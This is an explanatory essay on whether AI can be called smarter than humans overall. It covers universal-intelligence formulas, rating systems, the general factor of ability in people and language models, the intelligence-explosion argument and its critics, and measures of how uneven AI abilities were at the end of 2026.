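Some formulas can also be ruled out. The one with the logarithm goes wrong if girth is in metres. Someone with a 90-centimetre waist then has a girth of 0.9, whose logarithm is negative, so growing taller lowers their score. That makes the formula an unreasonable measure of size. Similarly, we can rule out any overall intelligence score that falls when a mind gets better at something.

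But size is much easier to compare than intelligence. It has only a few measures, all easily taken. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that length, mass and volume all have ratio scales. Geometry also links these measures. If an engineer doubles every length in a machine and keeps the materials the same, its volume and weight go up eightfold, so a machine far larger than a person on one measure is usually larger on the others too. Geometry does not link arithmetic with reading a scene, and whether anything else does is an empirical question. The list of abilities also has no obvious end, and each ability added gives people another chance to be ahead, whereas adding surface area to the measures of size would still leave the lorry larger than a person.

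Garfinkel and colleagues therefore defeat the argument that "smarter than humans" must be meaningless because intelligence has many measures. Size also has many measures, and "larger than a human" makes sense. They also defeat the inference that having many measures guarantees a permanent mixture of wins and losses, since a lorry is larger than a human on all of them. They do not show that AI will surpass humans on every measure, as a lorry does in size, rather than only on some, as a lamp post does. Someone who predicts on other grounds that people will always be better at something can accept their argument and keep that prediction.

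### A score for every possible environment

Any claim of dominance needs a list of abilities, and any list invites the complaint that somebody chose it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing by including everything. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, in their sense, is anything a computer could simulate that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game that pays the player for guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The formula is a weighted score:

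Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the terms for every possible environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

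The formula gives every agent a number, so it ranks all of them. Some of the results are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but they thought people might do no better than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses. Nobody can work out any agent's exact score, since no program can calculate K in general.

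A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. Chess takes one short command in a language that has "play chess" built in, and many lines in a language that does not. In the theory, an idealised computer called the reference machine serves as the language. Switching to another reference machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That is harmless for many purposes, but the weights halve with every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

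Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent does exactly what the favoured agent would do, and gives no reward after the first departure. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it carries almost all the weight in the score. An agent that never does anything can therefore be rated nearly the most intelligent agent possible. In another rigged case, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on the machine it was designed for, scores almost nothing. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine. They regard the machines in their proofs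 as unnatural, but they know of no successful way to define a natural one.

Settling on one computer would not satisfy every critic. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on the ones that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human bias, but they replaced the choice of tasks with the choice of a computer, and people can disagree about that too.

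Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other when the list includes every computable environment. If two agents behave differently, there is a point at which they would make different moves, and some environment rewards one agent's move forever and never rewards the other's. Legg and Hutter had given an informal example eight years earlier. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the man shoots them. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

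If "every ability" includes winning every possible game, the prediction that people will always be better than AI at something is trivially true, because some possible games are rigged in people's favor. Mice are better than people at something in the same sense. A claim that one mind dominates another, or a denial of that claim, is worth discussing only if the list of abilities excludes rigged games.

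### Ratings from contests

Chess players are rated on a single scale that nobody derived from a list of abilities. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how well one will do against the other. In the usual version, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. AI companies follow a similar ranking on the website Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Elo.

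Such a rating is misleading if the results form a cycle. For example, if one rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. If they all play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, which implies an even chance in every match even though the outcome of each is certain.

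Minds with different strengths can produce the same circle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat compete at three abilities, and whoever is better at two of the three wins. Ann scores 3, 2 and 1, Ben scores 1, 3 and 2, and Cat scores 2, 1 and 3. Ben beats Ann, Cat beats Ben, and Ann beats Cat. Every match has a clear winner, but none of the three is best overall. A circle needs at least three contenders, so a contest between one machine and one person always ends in a win or a tie. The problem can arise when people try to combine many such results into a single ranking.

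Ratings can mislead even when competitors don't beat each other in a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but Elo ratings that fit the first two results would predict that A beats C only about 57 percent of the time. Adding near-copies of one competitor can also distort the ratings, according to the same paper.

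How much these circles matter depends on the gap in skill between the players. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which analyses games including chess and StarCraft II, argues that real games are largely transitive, though the chances of winning don't combine as Elo assumes. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a common picture of real games as a spinning top, with skill running up the axis and the width showing how many circles exist at each level. Circles are common at medium skill and rarest at the highest skill. They are mostly a problem among players of similar strength, so they would matter little for an AI far above every human at a game.

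Language models used as judges also produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 20 models in a round-robin tournament. The resulting ranking matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena more closely than the ranking from AlpacaEval, which compares every model with one fixed opponent.

A better tournament still measures only success at the contests in it. In their survey of intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter discuss a 2002 proposal to extend chess-style ratings to a broad range of tasks. The researchers who proposed it acknowledged that they had not worked out which tasks to include or how much each should count. So a general rating also needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, and the contest organisers choose both.

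### Smarter than which humans?

The four-ability example compared an AI that scored 90, 80, 70 and 30 with a person who scored 50 on everything. If that person is a typical adult, the AI is smarter overall than a typical adult on most weightings. But if the best human at each ability scores 95, the AI is less smart than the best humans on every weighting, because it is behind on all four abilities.

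"The best human at each task" describes a combination of different people's abilities, such as the top mathematician's arithmetic and the top novelist's writing, that no one person has ever had. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass this combination at every task, and the forecasters' "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" at nearly every task. Chalmers's AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, a single individual who may be very bad at languages.

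Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that the AI systems of that time, joined into a single agent, would on average outperform any person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. His average includes tasks that no unaided person can do, such as telling from an image of someone's retina whether they smoke, so machines pass his test early. He also points out that people can't easily transfer their skills to one another, whereas a single AI could in theory hold all of them. People make up for this by dividing the work, which is how a few thousand experts can design and build an airliner that none of them could build alone. But groups also lose time to meetings and misunderstandings, so a large group can do worse at some tasks than its best member would alone.

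Garfinkel and colleagues joke about this kind of pooling when they argue that no machine can be larger than humans, because humans can always climb on each other's shoulders and have reached heights of up to 12 metres that way. Pooling makes humans harder to surpass, but many cranes are taller than 12 metres. A fair comparison would also let machines pool their efforts, and a company can run many copies of one AI system at once.

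The other joke, that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone, is true of size but need not be true of thinking. A novice who can overrule a chess program will make it play worse, and Yampolskiy expects the human half of any such partnership to become a "useless bottleneck". But people can also use AI systems without overruling them. Reeves fears AI that is more capable than humanity and has different goals. In a contest with such an AI, the human side would include every AI system that still did what people asked, so an AI could surpass every unaided person at everything and still be weaker than people and their AI systems combined.

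## Whether abilities rise and fall together

Taller children usually have longer arms and larger feet, so height is a useful summary of body size even though a body has many dimensions. An overall measure of intelligence could be useful in the same way if minds that do well at one mental task usually do well at others. If they don't, a single score leaves out most of what people would want to know, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel complained.

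Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation. It is 1 when one test score predicts another perfectly, 0 when it is no help, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Suppose a tester gives k tests to a large group, and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. The best single summary then captures this share of the differences between test-takers:

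share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests are uncorrelated, a single overall score captures 10 percent of the variance in their standardized results, so it is nearly useless as a summary. That share rises to 37 percent if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, and to 82 percent if the correlation is 0.8.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, contributed to all of the scores. Researchers later found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests (reviewed in Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

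To extract a general factor, a researcher first rescales the test scores to have the same average and spread. The researcher then finds the weights that make the weighted total vary most from person to person, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. That total is the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.) In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, a standard measure of how much scores differ.

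This method weights each test by how closely it correlates with the others, so nobody has to decide which abilities matter. But the weights don't measure importance, and the tester still picks the tests. With people, the choice of tests matters little, since general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The general factor also predicts educational attainment, performance at work and health. So it makes sense to call one person more intelligent than another. Still, the general factor leaves about half of the variance in test scores unexplained, and someone with a high general score may do badly on some tests.

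The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which takes its name from three psychologists, arranges abilities in a hierarchy. The general factor is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they have built up by learning. Narrow abilities are at the bottom. (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score on this theory in 2025.)

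Critics have long disputed what the general factor means. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that musical, spatial, social and other talents are separate intelligences that a single score obscures. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of mistaking a mathematical summary for a real thing in the head. Krakauer similarly distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain the regularity.

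Abilities can rise and fall together without a single general capacity behind them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests is enough to produce the pattern. If each test draws on a random half of a hundred independent mental processes, any two tests share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, even though no single process is involved in every test. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes arithmetic problems easier to follow.

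The reason people's abilities correlate matters a great deal for machines, though it hardly matters for comparing people, because a general factor summarizes their abilities whatever the cause. If one capacity produced all the others, engineers who improved it in a machine would improve the rest too. If the correlations come from the way children develop, a machine that develops differently might have a different general factor or none.

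Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice and have extended the dispute about its cause to many other species. A general factor describes differences within the group that took the tests, such as differences among mice, so these findings don't settle whether a squirrel is smarter than a parrot.

### The general factor in AI models

The same methods work on AI if researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023 with 29 language models and 27 tasks, and found three factors. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the earlier study and 0.73 in the later one, where a single factor accounted for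 about 66 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought the models' results looked more like achievement, or learned knowledge, than intelligence.

Studies of newer models also find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard, including four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Krakauer collected scores on well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models written versions of tasks that psychologists use on people.

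| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension | The same, if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% | 8% |

Some models appear more than once in Zhu's set of 96, at different reasoning settings. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent for another set of benchmarks, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

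The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component explains about half the variance in the underlying data. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

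To test how much a single number loses, Zhu also predicted models' scores on each of the four work benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven tests. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81 percent. The linear methods, which fitted best, predicted better with three factors, but methods based on decision trees predicted better with the average. So on ordinary benchmarks, one number summarises AI models at least as well as it summarises people.

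This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. If a list of models runs from 2019 to 2025, almost any two benchmarks will rank them in much the same order. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from about 75 to 60 percent, although the data were also compatible with no fall. Hou and colleagues adjusted for model size, and their figure fell from 39 to 27 percent. So the general factor in AI partly reflects progress and scale, but part of it remains after researchers adjust for them.

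Krakauer argues that this factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for only 64 percent among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has a dominant factor.

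Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities, but the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without them. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. If these remainders were random noise with equal spread, their average correlation would be −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remains between competition mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative.

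### Does one skill predict another?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. Her examples include models that beat people at advanced mathematics but fail at elementary problems. When researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, several models did much worse.

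If Mitchell means that a model's rank on one test doesn't predict its rank on another, the benchmark studies contradict her. Hou and colleagues provide a closer test because they compared how scores on the same kinds of task correlate in people and in models. Two of their tasks involve working memory: repeating a list of digits, and spotting when a letter matches one from two or three steps earlier. Scores on these two correlate at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, as Mitchell would expect. But the correlation between repeating digits and the Stroop task, in which the test-taker has to name a colour and ignore a conflicting word, is 0.44 in models and only 0.06 in people.

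Hou and colleagues also checked whether scores on tasks of the same type correlate more strongly than scores on tasks of different types. In a group of 345 people who did five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.16 higher within types than between them. The models showed no such difference. This gap between people and models could be due to chance, and the study covered only models with downloadable weights, many of them small. But the result suggests a narrower version of Mitchell's claim. A model's skill at one task helps predict its skill at others, but the tasks that psychologists group together aren't always the ones that correlate in a model.

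Picture puzzles are another exception. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave about ten models a picture version, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Models generally did better when the puzzles were in text. People did worse with text. Nine volunteers scored only about 44 percent on that version, whereas people in an earlier study averaged 81 percent on the pictures.

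Mitchell's examples also support a different claim, about human expectations. Anyone who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can do primary-school arithmetic, so we expect the same of a machine that wins one. Correlations across models between scores on different tasks can't show whether that expectation is sound, because they don't depend on how high the scores are.

### High correlations with a low score

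Suppose five successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 at written reasoning, and 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 at reading a visual scene. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single general score accounts for all the differences between the models, and it rises with each one. But if a typical person scores 50 on both, the newest model is far ahead of people at reasoning and still far behind them at reading a scene. A task that every model fails completely doesn't affect the general factor at all, because the models' scores on it don't differ.

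Establishing that AI has overtaken people overall requires comparing models with people on each ability, so a general factor among models isn't enough. Adding people to the test-takers might even weaken the factor, because people would score high on some tests where the models score low.

The factor could still be good evidence about the future if it came from a single underlying ability. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer adds that scores could also rise together because language models learn from overlapping text and companies train them with known benchmarks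 in mind.

Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, though it calls this evidence weak. The models that score highest on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models' excellence at coding did not make them excellent at mathematics. In a contingent world, AI could still keep improving at nearly everything, but only while developers kept paying for the data and computing power that each improvement needs.

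### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers restates Good's argument without an overall measure of intelligence, using two capacities that he labels G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of it can create systems with more still. H is any capacity we care about that increases with G, such as the capacity to do science or to create weapons. In the example that MIRI borrowed, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability. The argument has two premises:

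1. People can create a system with more G than they have, and each such system can create another that improves on it by at least the same proportion.
2. For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G that guarantees it.
3. So, unless something intervenes, both G and H will rise far above the human level.

If the first system has 1.1 times as much G as people do, every later generation multiplies G by at least 1.1, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. A war could interrupt this, as could a decision by people or machines to stop building successors. But the argument involves comparing minds on only one capacity at a time, never overall.

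Premise 2 allows H to rise slowly and unevenly as long as it has no ceiling, so it doesn't require a high correlation between G and H. A high correlation wouldn't be enough either. Suppose H goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5, always covering half the remaining distance to 20. It rises every time G does, but it never reaches a human level of 50. The benchmark studies therefore can't establish premise 2, and Chalmers calls it an open question how far different capacities correlate.

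The Claude models are some evidence against Chalmers's own example, since they were strong at programming without being exceptional at mathematics. But Chalmers also allows G to lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to create systems that have H. A machine programmer that is poor at mathematics might still build a system that is good at it. Even in Epoch AI's contingent world, where each ability needs separate work, machine programmers could do some of that work.

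The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the assumption about growth, arguing that Chalmers has too little evidence that improvements will stay as large from one generation to the next. Chalmers mainly cites Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that Turing was only a little better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer when the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and he notes that Chalmers's argument may not need general intelligence.

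Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is little evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The restated argument avoids this confusion if G means design ability throughout. But Thorstad points out that the example then fails because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing's lead over other people was small. Models now write software, so machines that design things exist, but that doesn't show that each generation will improve on the last by the same proportion.

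Thorstad's reasons for expecting growth to slow apply whatever G stands for. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Another is that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and imagines a gain of 10 percent that leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

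Thorstad also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings and other measures of performance. How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. Each extra 200 Elo points roughly triples a player's odds against the same opponent, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make his original argument fail. His restated version has the same problem. It doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it still needs a suitable scale for G, because "1.1 times as good at programming" means nothing without a ratio scale.

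If Thorstad is right, an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but AI could still overtake people at one ability after another. For example, if programming ability can be measured on a scale where percentages make sense, a system that starts 10 percent behind people and improves by 21 percent before it stalls will finish about 9 percent ahead.

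## How uneven current AI is, and whether its weaknesses are closing

Kevin Kelly predicted in 2017 that no single AI system would ever do everything better than people, and so far he has been right. At the end of 2026, the best systems solve mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but they misread pictures that few people would find difficult. This unevenness may not last.

### The profile at the end of 2026

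AI's most striking strength is mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. That same month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. AGI Society reports that Astra then formalized and verified the proof.

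Astra's scores for practical work on a computer are lower: 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. But these percentages don't show whether Astra is worse than people at such work, because nearly everyone would score below 41 percent on a hard enough test and most people would score above 90 percent on an easy one.

Vision is a clearer weakness, because testers can use questions that almost everybody gets right. The Decoder (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, contrasts a Google model's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with its poor reading of analogue clocks. The problem persisted in November, when Google released Humanity's First Exam. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes the exam as a test of whether models answer simple questions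 consistently. The exam's developers traced 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception.

AI systems also learn little from experience after training. GPT-6 Astra invents its own shorthand when it explores an unfamiliar environment, but it discards the shorthand afterwards and can't build on it in the next task, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Memory can matter a great deal even within one test. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard connecting software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's version, which keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

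AI remains unreliable on long tasks. Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the user needs 80 percent. Huxiu also describes an AI system that ran a small San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved time off without question and lost $62,000 in four months. People also fail at long projects and run shops badly, so these cases are weaker evidence of a human lead than the clocks are.

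Physical skill is the remaining large gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, except for self-driving cars. Scott Alexander used self-driving cars to illustrate uneven machine ability in 2017, but they have since become the best example of machines coping with a disorderly physical world.

### Measuring the unevenness

To say how uneven a profile is, one needs a common scale for abilities as different as mathematics and clock reading. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one based on how much people differ from each other. (They work at Google DeepMind, and this Altman is Dan, not OpenAI's Sam.) For each test, they calculate a z-score:

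z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. A z-score of 1 therefore means that a model scored higher than about 84 percent of people, and a z-score of −1 means that it scored lower than about 84 percent.

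Some scores would be enormous, since a computer can be thousands of standard deviations faster than people at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore clip them at a limit, for which they suggest 3. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores:

J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Here N is the number of tests, zᵢ is the score on test i, and z̄ is the mean score. The index is 0 if a model is equally far ahead of people on every test, or equally far behind.

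The worked example uses two tests, AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition with a top score of 15) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles). The table gives each raw score with its z-score in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean z-score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
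| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score, the calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The newer model is better on both tests. It is also less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and it can't support much more than that. With two tests, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a third test can easily change it. If Gemini 3 Pro had a z-score of −2 at reading clocks, its index would be 1.76, and it would look more jagged than the older model does on two tests.

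The human averages also come from different groups. The mathematics average is from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average is from ordinary adults. Compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise their indexes from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26.

Both tests also have a maximum score, so a system that could prove famous conjectures would score no higher on AIME than a school student with a perfect paper. A model with full marks on both tests would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of only 0.47, however good it was at mathematics. Some of the apparent smoothing between model generations may therefore come from tests that have become too easy.

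Clipping z-scores to between −3 and 3 hides differences at both ends. Two systems that are 4 and 400 standard deviations above the human average at arithmetic would both get a 3. At the bottom, suppose people average 98 percent at reading clocks, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that gets 90 percent right has a z-score of −4 and one that gets 10 percent right has −44. Clipping turns both into −3, even though the first model makes only occasional mistakes and the second can't read a clock. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a recognisable human level, such as the top 1 percent (a z-score of 2.3) or the top 0.1 percent (3.1).

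The index also doesn't show whether people are still ahead at anything. A system with z-scores of 1 and 3 has the same index as one with −1 and 1, although only the second is below the human average at something. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tests and still has an index of 0.91. Kelly's prediction depends on the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant abilities.

So when Morris and colleagues write that AI's abilities will "likely remain" jagged, they could be right even if AI overtakes people at everything. They also mention the opposing view that jaggedness is temporary, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at.

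### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to list the abilities a machine would need to count as AGI, which it defines as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent.

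| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, which means keeping what one has recently learned, such as yesterday's conversation or the plot of a film seen last weekend. Retrieval covers the recall of stored facts, including the ability to avoid hallucinating, or making things up. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for mental rotation and similar visual reasoning.

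Hallucination was still a serious weakness in models released after GPT-5. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 percent of the questions on one test correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Those figures add up to more than 100, so the hallucination rate must be a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. On that reading, it gave wrong answers to about 40 percent of all the questions and declined to answer only about 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 gave fewer correct answers (43 percent) but also fewer wrong ones (about 33 percent).

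No later total is available. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics can't raise the mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points.

The framework has limits, several of which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out movement and touch, and its equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. A system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

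Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a stronger objection to averaging, which is that it lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. A system that scores 100 and 0 on two abilities has the same average as one that scores 50 on both. The harmonic mean is much stricter and falls to zero if any score is zero. Fourati calculates a range of means, from the ordinary one to the harmonic one, and averages the results. GPT-4 scores only 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent on this measure, and both score 0 on the harmonic mean alone.

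Those low totals depend heavily on one domain. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would rise by 3 points, but its harmonic mean would rise from zero to about 50 percent. Fourati's intermediate figures also depend on a technical choice. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so it should also be zero if any score is zero. Fourati gets 16 percent for GPT-5 by replacing the zero with a tiny number, and a number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8 percent. Fourati is right that an average can hide a missing ability, but the 24 percent figure depends on the choice of formula as much as the 57 percent figure does.

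The treatment of workarounds is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a huge file of past conversations each time it answers. They object that this takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of accumulated material. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason at length in writing before it answers, which arguably uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in reasoning. People do the same with pencil and paper. The distinction between an ability and a workaround may be worth keeping when comparing human and machine minds. It matters less when predicting what a machine can do, since a shop assistant who writes down every order may serve customers as well as one who remembers them.

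### Why some gaps might last

Kelly's essay on The Technium gives a general reason to expect permanent weaknesses in AI. It argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once, so a "Swiss-army knife" mind would do many things passably but none very well, and specialised minds would beat it at each one. Kelly thinks people overlook this because they wrongly believe their own minds are general-purpose.

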